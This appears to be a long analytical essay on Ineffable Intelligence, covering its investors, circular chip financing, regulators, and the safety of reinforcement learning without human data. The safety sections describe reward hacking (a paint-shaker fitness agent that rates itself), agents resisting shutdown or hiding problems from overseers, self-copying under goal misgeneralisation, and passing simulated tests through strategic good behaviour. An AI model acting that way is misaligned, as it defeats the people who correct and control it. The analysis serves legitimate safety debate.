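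A third theory is that Nvidia wants a stake in whichever method wins. It joined six of the seven neolab rounds compared earlier, and Radical found no investor more active in AI model companies. But in Nvidia's results for the quarter to April 2026, Huang said that its platform "powers every frontier and open source model". If so, Nvidia will profit by selling chips to the winner even if it owns no shares, so this motive looks weaker.

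Nvidia could lose sales if the winning AI company uses another company's chips or needs far fewer chips. If Ineffable discovered a method that needed a hundredth of the usual computing power, Nvidia's shares in it would offer some protection, since they might rise sharply while Nvidia's sales fell. But $250 million buys only 4.9% of Ineffable, which would be small compensation for a company with revenue of more than $100 billion a quarter.

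A better reason for Nvidia to support many labs is that it doesn't want to depend on a few customers. In Nvidia's results for the quarter to July, Huang said that a year earlier "one lab alone was driving the buildout", but that there was now "a golden age of new AI labs and startups". A supplier with only a few giant customers has less bargaining power, especially when some of them design their own chips. According to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), the largest cloud and internet companies accounted for $60.1 billion of Nvidia's $107.6 billion in data-centre revenue in the quarter to October. Revenue from smaller cloud companies, industry and other businesses made up the other $47.5 billion, and had almost tripled in a year.

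Ineffable only partly serves this aim. It rents its Nvidia chips through Google, so the direct buyer is still a hyperscaler. Learning about new workloads is the best-supported strategic motive, because Nvidia put it in writing and assigned engineers to it. Nvidia may also have thought the shares were a good investment.

### The Google Cloud agreement

In June 2026, Ineffable chose Google Cloud, which rents out Google's computers, as its "preferred cloud partner". Google Cloud wrote that Ineffable would deploy "one of the largest clusters" of A5X, Google's system built on Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips. Silver said Ineffable had evaluated the options and found Google the best fit for its reinforcement learning. Neither side disclosed the number of chips, the length of the agreement or the price.

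Google's announcement mentions the $1.1 billion seed round but not Google's part in it. Ashurst, the law firm that advised Google on the investment, confirms that Google was one of the investors. Someone who read only the announcement would take Ineffable for an independent customer that had compared the market and picked Google, when Google had been one of its announced backers for seven weeks. Ineffable may still have compared providers thoroughly, and Google may well have made the best offer. But Thomas Kurian, Google Cloud's chief executive, presented the choice as a sign of how "leading AI innovators are choosing Google Cloud", and Google's part-ownership of Ineffable makes the choice weaker evidence of that.

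Google's announcement of the partnership is dated 16 June, so Kahn's September statement that the companies had announced it in July is almost certainly a slip. Stanciuc reported the partnership from Google Cloud's London summit on 16 June, as did Adshead (2026) in *Ineffable Intelligence strikes Google Cloud deal for Vera Rubin GPU power*. Adshead also called Google the exclusive partner, which goes further than "preferred". Ineffable seems free to use other suppliers.

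Google Cloud and four other cloud companies had begun to receive Vera Rubin systems by November, according to secwatch.observer, so Ineffable's cluster may already be running.

### Google's possible motives

Kurian explained in his statement why Google was pleased to win a customer. Neither the statement nor Ashurst's notice gives Google's reasons for buying shares, so those reasons have to be inferred.

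The simplest explanation for Google's investment is cloud revenue. Google wants neolabs as customers, and in April Google Cloud (2026) announced that Thinking Machines, a customer since 2025, would use more of its services. But Google was not among the named investors in Thinking Machines' 2025 round. If Google can win such a customer without owning shares in it, the wish for revenue explains the June agreement better than the April investment. The shares may still have helped, because cloud companies compete hard for well-funded labs and an early investor gets to know the founders before they choose a supplier.

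Google also presumably earns less from renting Nvidia chips to Ineffable than it would from renting out its own TPUs. It has to buy the Nvidia chips first, and Nvidia's gross profit is about three-quarters of the sale price.

Google may also have invested to hedge its spending on large language models, though its stake would probably offset little of the loss if Gemini became obsolete. Google has invested enormous sums in Gemini, and Silver is betting that a different method will overtake it. If he is right, Google's shares in Ineffable will rise as Gemini loses value. The amount Google invested is undisclosed, but if it was $250 million, the reported minimum for Nvidia, Google would own 4.9% of Ineffable. If later funding rounds halved that share and Ineffable eventually became worth $500 billion, Google's stake would be worth about $12 billion. This would be a superb return, but a small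 sum for a company worth trillions of dollars.

Google already has a better hedge in DeepMind, which still does its own research on reinforcement learning and published DiscoRL only months before Silver left. If a superlearner began to work, Google could put far more computing power into the idea than Ineffable can afford. As a shareholder, Google might also learn earlier than others that the idea was working, although that depends on what information Ineffable has agreed to share. Companies often give less information to investors that could use it to compete with them.

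Ties to departing staff may matter more to Google than the size of the financial hedge. Besides Silver, four of the six people Ineffable now calls cofounders came from DeepMind. By Radical's count, DeepMind has produced more neolab founders than the other three frontier labs combined. Kahn writes that such departures have contributed to a perception that DeepMind is struggling. Silver had left in January, so by April Google could no longer keep him, but buying shares was a fairly cheap way to stay connected to him.

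Researchers who leave Google sometimes come back. In 2024 Google rehired Noam Shazeer, who had left to found the chatbot company Character.AI, in a deal that also gave Google a licence to the startup's technology. An existing relationship with Ineffable could make a similar deal easier if the company ran into trouble. But funding people who leave may also encourage others to leave.

Alphabet invested in Flapping Airplanes through its venture arm, GV, but Ashurst and Ineffable's other announcements name Google itself as an investor in Ineffable. This hints at a strategic purpose, since GV invests mainly to make money, but a large company can also choose one investment arm over another for administrative reasons.

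### How much of the money goes in a circle

Nvidia and Google both own shares in Ineffable and earn money from its spending on computing. The April round is therefore an example of circular financing, in which a supplier invests in a customer that buys the supplier's products. Open Magazine's *Nvidia's AI Financing Deals May Face Tighter US Scrutiny Over Financial Stability* (2026) also applies the term to loans and guarantees that a supplier gives its customers. The arrangement is legal and fairly common, and whether it is a problem depends largely on how much money circulates this way.

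Ineffable hasn't published a budget, so this example assumes that it spends 60% of the $1.1 billion on computing. That fits Radical's estimate that computing takes well over half of a neolab's spending. The example also assumes that half of the computing money reaches Nvidia, that Google keeps the other half to cover buildings, electricity, staff and profit, and that Nvidia invested exactly $250 million.

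| Hypothetical flow | Nvidia's money | Other investors' money | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invested in Ineffable | $250 million | $850 million | $1,100 million |
| Spent on computing (60%) | $150 million | $510 million | $660 million |
| Reaches Nvidia (half of that) | $75 million | $255 million | $330 million |

Nvidia would receive $330 million for its chips, of which only $75 million would be money it had invested itself. The other $255 million, or 77%, would come from Sequoia, Lightspeed, Google, the British state and other investors.

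At Nvidia's recent gross margin of about 75%, sales of $330 million would still bring in about $247 million of gross profit, almost exactly the amount it invested. If Ineffable would otherwise have bought nothing from Nvidia, Nvidia would in effect have got its shares for almost nothing. If Ineffable would have rented the same chips anyway, the investment earned Nvidia no extra sales, and it paid the full price for the shares. The effective price was probably somewhere between the two.

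Either way, Nvidia clearly didn't invest in Ineffable to make its revenue look better, because these sales would barely show in its accounts. Nvidia (2026) reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter to 25 October. The hypothetical $330 million is 0.28% of that, or about six hours of sales, and Ineffable would probably spend it over several years. It is 0.15% of the $215.9 billion that Nvidia reported for the whole of its previous fiscal year.

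### The case against circular financing

The critics are concerned about Nvidia's deals as a whole. Foroohar, in *This is the problem with the circular AI economy*, compares Nvidia's financing of its customers to a Jenga tower and asks what would happen if it collapsed. They mainly worry that purchases funded by a supplier make demand look stronger than it is, because they don't show that AI companies earn enough from their own customers to keep buying. Neolabs are an extreme case. Ineffable, for example, has no customers, so its investors pay for every chip it rents.

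There is a precedent from the late 1990s, when Lucent and other makers of telecoms equipment lent customers money to buy their products. Many of those customers failed, so the manufacturers lost both the loans and future sales.

Nvidia's figures partly support the critics. The company invested $17.5 billion in the year to January 2026, or about 8% of that year's revenue, so even if all of that money had come back as chip purchases, 92% of its sales would have had another source. In the following quarter, however, the value of its holdings in private companies rose by $21.1 billion, or 26% of that quarter's $81.6 billion revenue. Nvidia can't have financed 26% of its sales this way, because part of the rise may reflect higher valuations rather than new money, and startups spend what they raise over several years and on many things besides chips. But circular financing was evidently growing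 faster than Nvidia's overall business.

Nvidia's broader answer is that the demand is genuine. In the results for the quarter to July, Huang said AI is doing useful work, its output is "productive and profitable", and "compute is revenue". This argument is fairly strong for OpenAI and Anthropic, which sell AI services worth tens of billions of dollars a year. It doesn't apply to Ineffable, for which computing power is purely a cost and will be for years.

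Two other points favour Nvidia. It bought shares in Ineffable, whereas Lucent lent its customers money. If Ineffable fails, Nvidia loses its investment, but Ineffable has no debt to default on. Nvidia can also afford the losses. Its net income in the quarter to October was $65.3 billion, so it could have written off all its private holdings, valued at $43.4 billion in April, and still made a profit. But the startups would be most likely to fail in a slump, when Nvidia's chip sales would also be falling.

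### What regulators have found

The US Federal Reserve discussed circular financing in its November 2026 financial stability report. According to the summary by 樊 (2026) in *美联储重磅报告*, chipmakers often guarantee the future value of chips that customers use as loan collateral, and chipmakers and hyperscalers usually buy shares in the same customers. The Fed concluded that these suppliers may be much more exposed to a downturn than their balance-sheet debts suggest.

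For example, suppose a company borrows money to buy $100 million of chips, and the chipmaker promises the lender that the chips will be worth at least $50 million in three years. If demand stays strong, the chipmaker pays nothing. If demand collapses and the chips are worth only $20 million, the chipmaker owes $30 million when its shares in the borrower have probably lost most of their value too. Ineffable rents its chips, so it has no obvious need for such a loan.

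The Fed's largest number covers much more than circular deals. Lichtenberg (2026), in *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion*, reports that seven companies have $3 trillion of AI leases, contracts and guarantees that don't appear on their balance sheets as debt. An ordinary lease on a data centre isn't circular. The Fed described a risk to the financial system and didn't accuse anyone of misconduct. It also noted that the hyperscalers' strong cash flow had limited their need to borrow, at least until 2026.

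The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) is investigating Nvidia, but apparently not over its startup investments. *SEC examines Nvidia accounting as shares log longest slide since 2008* (Dina, 2026) summarises press reports that the inquiry covers accounting issues and whether Nvidia's disclosures misled investors. The reports highlight a change in how Nvidia breaks down its revenue by country, which no longer lists Singapore. *Nvidia faces US accounting probe amid deepening turmoil* (The New Indian Express, 2026) describes the inquiry as being at an early stage and its link to that change as uncertain. Lawmakers and US states are separately asking whether Nvidia got around limits on chip exports to China, according to *A look at the investigations involving Nvidia, Jensen Huang and Megaspeed* (CBS News). By early December 2026, no regulator had announced a finding that Nvidia's startup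 investments had inflated its sales.

Open Magazine reports a prediction of stricter rules from unnamed executives in Taiwan's chip industry. Stricter rules are possible, but the executives can only guess at what US officials will do. One of them also said that Huang's return on 23 November, after he had resigned on 12 November over his personal conduct, had eased concerns about Nvidia's promises to finance other companies. Labs that rely on such promises are therefore exposed to trouble at Nvidia that is unrelated to their research. Ineffable is less exposed than most because it raised its money in April.

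### What Britain hoped to get

The British state's aims are the easiest to document because its officials explained them at length. In the UK government's *UK backs company building breakthrough AI that can discover new knowledge*, technology secretary Liz Kendall said the country should be an "AI maker" and not just an "AI taker". The government also called homegrown AI essential to national security and economic power. George Mills, an investment director at the British Business Bank, said the bank was pleased to help strategically important businesses "scale and stay in the UK".

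The money came from two places. The British Business Bank, the government's economic development bank, invested $20 million through a subsidiary called British Patient Capital. The Sovereign AI Fund, which the government had launched only weeks before, invested an undisclosed amount. The fund's typical investment is £1 million to £10 million, although the government added that every company's circumstances are different. At $1.35 to the pound, that range gives:

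| Investor | Amount | Share of the round | Share of the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| British Business Bank | $20 million | 1.8% | 0.4% |
| Sovereign AI, if typical | $1.35–13.5 million | 0.1–1.2% | 0.03–0.26% |
| Both | $21.35–33.5 million | 1.9–3.0% | 0.4–0.7% |

Ineffable hardly needed Sovereign AI's money. Even if Sovereign AI invested at the top of its typical range, the other investors supplied nearly $1.07 billion.

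Such a small stake gives the state almost no voting power. Under British company law, blocking a major change to a company's constitution normally takes more than 25% of the votes, and even forcing the directors to call a shareholders' meeting takes 5%. Small investors in startups also commonly agree in advance to sell if the main shareholders accept a takeover. A 0.4% stake in DeepMind would not have let the government stop Google from buying the company in 2014.

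The state could have negotiated special rights by contract, such as a promise to keep the headquarters in London, but neither public body has announced any. Sovereign AI did obtain a right of first refusal on future investments in several startups in return for time on public supercomputers. Ineffable was not among the six companies named in its April announcement as recipients of such time.

Ministers have a much stronger tool in the National Security and Investment Act 2021, which lets them review a takeover and block it if it threatens national security, even if the state owns no shares. But the act can't make researchers stay in Britain, and it doesn't help a company that needs money or staff.

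Practical help may therefore matter more than the investment. Sovereign AI (2026) lists visas, access to the country's largest AI supercomputers, and the "unique levers of the British state" among its offers to startups, including Ineffable. Supercomputer access is valuable to a startup with £5 million, but much less so to one that can rent a huge cluster from Google. Visas could be more useful to Ineffable, because no private investor can offer them and the company recruits from a small, international group of researchers.

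The state's investment probably did not bring Ineffable to London, since the company was already there five months before the state announced that it had invested. Silver's university post is also in London, and DeepMind's offices there give him many former colleagues to hire from. Josephine Kant, who runs Sovereign AI's investments, said its job was to make sure that ambitious founders "never have to choose" between their ambition and their home, but there is little sign that Silver faced that choice in April.

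He may face it later, if Ineffable needs many billions of dollars and the investors who can supply them would prefer an American company. By then the government will have known the company for years, which may be the most it can reasonably expect for $20 million. That relationship could help ministers learn early if the company is thinking of leaving and what might persuade it to stay, but it won't decide where Ineffable is based. The state may also make a profit, though even a very large one would be small next to the national budget.

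To keep its 0.4% stake, the British Business Bank will have to invest again each time Ineffable sells new shares. If the company raised another $3.3 billion, for example, the bank would have to invest about $13 million.

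## Safety claims for a system that learns without human data

Ineffable wants to build a system that knows more than its makers, and its backers, including the British state, have funded the attempt. Silver and the backers have said far less about how people would keep such a system under control.

### What Silver and his investors claim

Silver's most specific claim, made to WIRED, is that simulations will help with testing because developers can watch how an agent treats others, including lesser intelligences. "We can actually see what kind of behavior emerges from ..." he said. If he is right, developers could use simulations to find bad behaviour. He didn't say that simulations would prevent it, or what Ineffable would do if it found any.

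Ravi Mhatre, a cofounder of Lightspeed, told WIRED that he had pressed Silver on safety. He said he believes the approach may be a better way to build aligned AI, meaning AI that pursues what people want it to pursue, because the approach depends less on learning from human behaviour.

The other investors mostly vouch for Silver himself. Index Ventures wrote that it "pushed hard on governance" before investing, but did not say what it asked for or what Silver agreed to. In a section on building the system safely in *Move 37, Ten Years On* (2026), Lightspeed argues that the technology's course "depends heavily on who is building it", but names no test, limit or oversight body. Lightspeed sets a higher standard than a founder's good character in *AI safety vs AI scalability is a false dichotomy*, where it argues that people need robust technology that stays ahead of frontier AI to remain in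 control, and calls governance frameworks critical.

Ineffable doesn't appear to have published a safety framework or any account of its governance. None of the six new cofounders has a safety role in Kahn's account, and none of the three vacancies in Fast AI Jobs' November 2026 listing, *Member of Technical Staff, Simulated Universes*, is a safety role. I put little weight on job titles at a company with at most 50 staff, where researchers may well work on safety without a safety title. The missing documents matter more, because outsiders have no published commitments to hold the company to.

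"Welcome to the Era of Experience" is the fullest statement of Silver's views on safety. Silver and Sutton write that agents that act alone for months give people fewer chances to step in, and so require "a high bar of trust and responsibility". But they also claim that learning from experience could make AI safer in some ways. An agent could notice that it is upsetting people and change its behaviour. People could correct a badly chosen reward as they went along. And experiments in the physical world take time, which may slow an AI system's self-improvement.

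The last of these benefits hardly applies to Ineffable, at least at first, because it plans to train in simulators. In a day and a half, AlphaGo Zero went from random moves to beating the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol. In the interview *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center, argues that even a system trained entirely inside a data centre could have abilities that left people very little chance of controlling it. Slow experiments would still limit what a superlearner could discover about medicines or materials, but not how good it became at planning or writing software.

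### Who writes the reward

The rules of Go determine who wins, so DeepMind didn't have to decide what goal to give AlphaGo Zero. Ineffable's staff will have to write the reward for a system that learns in an open-ended world, and it may not match what they want. The standard example of this problem is an agent that scored highly in the boat-racing game *CoastRunners* by circling to collect points instead of finishing the course.

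Silver and Sutton's proposal to base rewards on results does avoid one kind of mistake. Lecture slides from UT Austin describe an agent on a grid that loses a point for every step that doesn't lead towards a goal. If somebody moves the goal, or the designer was wrong about which steps lead there, the agent learns to follow bad directions efficiently. Rewarding the agent for reaching the goal, rather than for the steps it takes, removes that problem.

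Results are hard to measure, though. In the proposal's own example of an agent that helps a user get fit, the agent might earn 1 point for every 1,000 steps on the user's fitness tracker. To allow for correction, the user also rates the service from −10 to 10, and the designer adds that rating, multiplied by a weight w, to the reward. The numbers below are invented, and the paint shaker comes from safety researcher Steven Byrnes's critique of the proposal.

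| Plan | Steps recorded | User's rating | Reward, w = 0 | Reward, w = 1 | Reward, w = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suggest a daily walk | 8,000 | 5 | 8 | 13 | 58 |
| Nag the user all day | 12,000 | −5 | 12 | 7 | −38 |
| Attach the tracker to a paint shaker | 144,000 | −10 | 144 | 134 | 44 |
| Do that, and enter the rating itself | 144,000 | 10 | 144 | 154 | 244 |

With no feedback, the paint shaker easily outscores the walk. A small weight on feedback doesn't change this, but a weight of 10 does, so the correction works among the first three plans as Silver and Sutton hope. It fails with the last plan, because an agent that can enter the rating itself gets the most from both parts of the formula. No positive weight will make the walk score higher than that plan.

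The designer could put the rating form out of the agent's reach, which may be enough for a weak agent. A more capable agent might find other ways to get a 10, such as pestering, deceiving or threatening the user.

In *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, Byrnes (2025) argues that every combination of real-world signals that Silver and Sutton's network could choose as the reward would lead a powerful enough agent to do something terrible, so a clever method of choosing among them doesn't help.

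The proposal has another problem if Ineffable means to use it. The network that turns "improve my fitness" into a formula has to understand the request, and the obvious way to achieve that is to train it on human text. Ineffable could use an ordinary language model for this and keep human data out of the agent itself. But then the safety of the superlearner would depend on the kind of model it is supposed to surpass, and the agent might learn to exploit that model's mistakes.

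This matters because language models have made it much easier to tell an AI system what to do. In *Foom & Doom 2* (Byrnes, 2025), a follow-up to the critique, Byrnes expects failures like the boat race to "come roaring back" in future systems because designers write reinforcement-learning rewards in code, not in natural language. A user who asks a language model for a fitness plan can trust it to know that paint shakers don't count, whereas someone writing a reward in code has to rule them out.

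### Whether people could keep correcting the agent

Reinforcement-learning researchers routinely deal with bad rewards. They train an agent, watch what it does, and if they don't like it, they switch it off, change the reward and train it again. Silver described something similar on DeepMind's podcast, in a passage that Byrnes quotes. He said an agent told to make paperclips would notice people's distress when it made too many, and would change its aims before it paved over the world. He added, "I don't want to claim that we have the answers", and said an enormous amount of research remained.

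Byrnes accepts that this cycle works well today and expects it to keep working for some time. He thinks it will fail once an agent is good enough at planning in the real world to treat correction as another obstacle. Just as someone who expects the cafeteria to be closed packs a lunch, an agent that would lose reward by being switched off has a reason to prevent it, or to hide whatever would make people want to do it. Silver and Sutton count an experienced agent's potential to learn to work around malfunctioning hardware as a safety benefit, but a machine that somebody has deliberately switched off may look much the same to the agent.

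Even a perfect reward might not make an agent safe. An agent that plans ahead judges its plans by learned estimates of their value, since the reward arrives only after it has acted. Training brings those estimates close to the true reward in familiar situations, but they can be badly wrong in new ones, a failure called goal misgeneralisation. Usually the agent gets less reward than it expected and adjusts, but the adjustment comes too late if the plan was to copy itself onto outside computers or rewrite its own reward.

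A commenter on Byrnes's post objected that perhaps nobody can build an extremely capable agent without first solving most of this problem. An agent that always finds an easy way to score never learns anything difficult, so a company that wants a superlearner has a commercial reason to fix its rewards. Another commenter replied that developers will patch the cases they test, and the agent will behave well until it meets a more extreme one. Both could be right, since Ineffable can't get far unless it stops its agents from cheating in its simulators, but it can still make a lot of progress with rewards that fail only when the agents have real power.

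Patel reports that Christiano holds a similar view about AI in general. Christiano thinks that fixing such failures and building better graders will help for the next few generations of models, but that no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence. His doubt therefore applies to Ineffable's rivals too.

Byrnes's boldest prediction is that, without some new invention, a powerful agent of this kind would be as indifferent to people as a sociopath and would only pretend to be kind. He argues this from how the algorithms work, and nobody has an agent capable enough to test it on. The prediction also assumes that the agent plans far ahead in the real world, which a superlearner confined to a simulator would not do. His more modest claim is that nobody has yet written down a reward with a strong reason to think it would be safe in an agent that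 powerful. This is much harder to dispute, and it is enough to undermine Mhatre's optimism. Byrnes, who works on the problem full-time, thinks a solution probably exists but says he doesn't have one.

Sutton replied to the essay within days on X, where Byrnes answered him. Silver doesn't seem to have published a detailed response. His remarks to WIRED a year later add to the paper the idea of watching agents in simulation. That might help Ineffable notice a bad reward, but it doesn't explain how to write a good one. Byrnes had asked for pseudocode, a rough outline of the program that would compute the reward, so that others could look for flaws in it. Publishing it would take little effort and reveal little about how Ineffable trains its agents.

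### Whether good behaviour in a simulation would carry over

A simulator is still a very good place to make mistakes. Ineffable could put a strong agent among weaker ones thousands of times, vary the circumstances, and see whether it helps, ignores or exploits them. Using weaker agents is a good choice because treating them decently with nothing to gain is a harder test than cooperating with equals, which an agent may do only because it has to.

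Even a perfect test record gives limited reassurance. Suppose an agent completes 10,000 trials without harming a weaker agent. If the true chance of harm per trial is p, the chance of that record is (1 − p)^10,000, which falls to 5% when p is about 0.0003. So the tests can't comfortably rule out a rate of 3 in 10,000, which would mean about 300 cases of harm over a million encounters with people. This estimate also assumes that encounters with people resemble the trials, which is in doubt.

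Good behaviour may not carry over from the simulator to the real world as well as skills do. An agent that leaves the simulator with a wrong idea of how objects fall will correct it when its plans fail. A wrong idea of how to treat people isn't corrected this way, because exploiting them might work, and the agent would learn otherwise only if somebody had built that into the reward. A superlearner could therefore adapt quickly to the real world in other respects without learning to treat people well, which is what Silver wants to test.

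What the agent knows about its situation also matters. If it doesn't know that a world exists outside the simulator, its behaviour there is probably sincere, but people learn little about what it will do once it finds out. If it does know, and can work out that its makers will release it only if it behaves well, a patient, selfish agent would behave as well as a kind one. Either way, the agent that passed the tests would keep changing after release, because Silver and Sutton want agents that go on learning for years.

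Simulation could let Ineffable find problems before anyone gets hurt, since bad behaviour in a simulator would be strong evidence that something is wrong. Good behaviour would be considerably weaker evidence that the system is safe.

### Whether people could read its reasoning

If behaviour isn't conclusive, the next best evidence is the reasoning behind it. Many language models write out their reasoning in ordinary words before they answer. The words don't always reflect what the model is computing, but people can read them and look for signs of trouble.

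Silver and Sutton hope that a self-taught system will find more efficient ways to think than human language, but acknowledge that this may make AI systems harder to interpret. Huang and Lin write that agents trained purely in an environment can develop "non-human strategies" for reasoning, but do not mention this drawback.

Earlier systems show what people could still inspect in a system that learns without human data. AlphaGo Zero's search statistics show how often it considered each move and how highly it rated the result, which reveals what the program prefers but not why. A second network, like the one that turned LeWorldModel's forecasts back into pictures, might show what a superlearner predicts will happen if it carries out a plan, but it wouldn't show which part of the outcome the agent is aiming for.

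People sometimes don't need to understand how a system reasons. According to Silver and Sutton, AlphaProof proves theorems differently from human mathematicians. This does no harm because a computer checks every line. If Ineffable's system only produced proofs, its private reasoning would matter much less. But Silver told WIRED that he wants superintelligence to discover new forms of government and economics, and no program can check whether a new economic policy is good for people.

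Some of Silver's former colleagues at DeepMind have chosen the opposite trade-off with MONA, a training method that rewards an agent one step at a time and relies on an overseer to judge whether each step looks like a good idea. The agent then has no incentive to carry out long plans that its overseer can't follow. Silver and Sutton object to judging steps in advance because it stops an agent from finding strategies that people underrate. Byrnes points out that they want agents to make effective plans that people don't understand, which is the ability MONA is meant to prevent. He thinks MONA is too limiting to lead to general intelligence, so he doesn't claim that Silver has overlooked an easy answer.

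### What disappears along with the human data

Mhatre's argument has some merit. Human text contains many lies, threats and attempts at manipulation, and a model that learns to predict that text also learns to produce them. A system that never reads human text won't pick up these habits by imitation.

Leaving out human data removes examples of bad behaviour but not the incentives for it, so a system can still invent such behaviour itself. Poker programs that trained by playing against themselves learned to bluff because bluffing wins money. In a simulated world where agents compete for scarce resources, deceiving a rival will sometimes be rewarded too, and reinforcement learning makes rewarded behaviour more likely.

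Learning without human data removes good examples of behavior as well as bad ones, which Byrnes argues could matter more for a superlearner than for a language model. In pretraining, a language model that sees people respond to bad news with sympathy becomes more likely to write something sympathetic itself, because predicting text and producing it are the same operation. A reinforcement learner that watches someone comfort a friend learns only that people do this, and has no reason to do the same unless comforting people brings it reward. Byrnes therefore takes the pleasant manner of today's language models as some evidence about them, with caveats, but would give the same manner in a superlearner almost no weight.

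Training on human data only partly protects the leading labs. Byrnes wrote in 2025 that language models were showing small but growing amounts of ruthless behaviour as they got more of their ability from reinforcement learning. If that continues, the labs' models will share more of Ineffable's problem, though they will still start with human habits that Ineffable's system lacks.

It is unclear whether a superlearner would develop decent values by itself. Sriramagiri and colleagues cite evolution as proof that intelligence can arise without imitation. Evolution also produced sympathy in at least one species, so agents that live together in a rich simulation might acquire something like it. But evolution produced many intelligent predators too, and human sympathy developed among creatures of roughly equal strength who needed one another, whereas a superlearner wouldn't need people for long.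 Byrnes thinks the human brain has some built-in reward that makes kindness feel good, and that copying it might work, but nobody yet knows how that part of the brain operates.

### Whether AI law applies to Ineffable

The main American laws on advanced AI largely don't apply to companies like Ineffable, because they single out developers by revenue. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, reserves its heaviest duties for "large frontier developers", which have to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. A company is in that group only if it has trained or begun to train a very large model and had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. Ineffable has no revenue, and money from investors doesn't count.

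The law also counts the revenue of a developer's affiliates, which are companies that control it, are controlled by it, or share a controlling owner with it. Google and Nvidia each take in far more than $500 million, but a stake of around 5% is far too small to make either one an affiliate.

SB 53 places lighter duties on developers of any size whose models took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. They have to publish a report when they release such a model and tell the state about critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. Ineffable could plausibly cross that line with its cluster from Google. If each chip managed 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, 10,000 chips would need

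10²⁶ ÷ (10¹⁵ × 10⁴) = 10⁷ seconds

or about 116 days. Lawyers could still argue over whether the law fits, since it covers models trained on "a broad data set" and a superlearner generates its experience as it goes. It's also unclear how much California can demand of a London company that sells nothing there.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 with the same $500 million revenue threshold, so its duties to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents within 72 hours won't apply to Ineffable either. The version that the state legislature passed in June 2025 instead covered developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing to train their largest models. That would have been a much better test for neolabs, since Ineffable could reach $100 million by spending a tenth of its seed round.

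Revenue thresholds spare small businesses from paperwork, which is reasonable when a company's sales are a fair guide to what it can build. Sales are not a fair guide for neolabs such as Safe Superintelligence and Thinking Machines, which have each raised billions of dollars but have revenue well below the threshold.

The European Union's AI Act covers general-purpose AI models regardless of revenue. It defines them as models that show "significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. A working superlearner would fit that description better than any language model. But the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. A system that moved simulated bodies and solved problems without words would not meet the second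 condition, however general it was, and the guidelines exclude models that play chess or video games. The rule is only indicative, so the Commission could still decide that a superlearner without language counts as general-purpose.

How the Act treats research probably matters more to Ineffable than how it treats language. The definition excludes models that a developer uses only for research, development or prototyping before putting them on the market. Ineffable may go years without releasing anything, so it could train a very capable system before the Act's duties for general-purpose models began to apply. During those years, Silver plans to rely on simulations to find out how his agents behave.

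When Ineffable was founded in November 2025, Britain had no comparable law for developers of advanced AI. Britain's AI Security Institute tests models by agreement with their developers. The government could have asked for such an agreement when it invested, but neither the British Business Bank nor Sovereign AI has announced any safety conditions.
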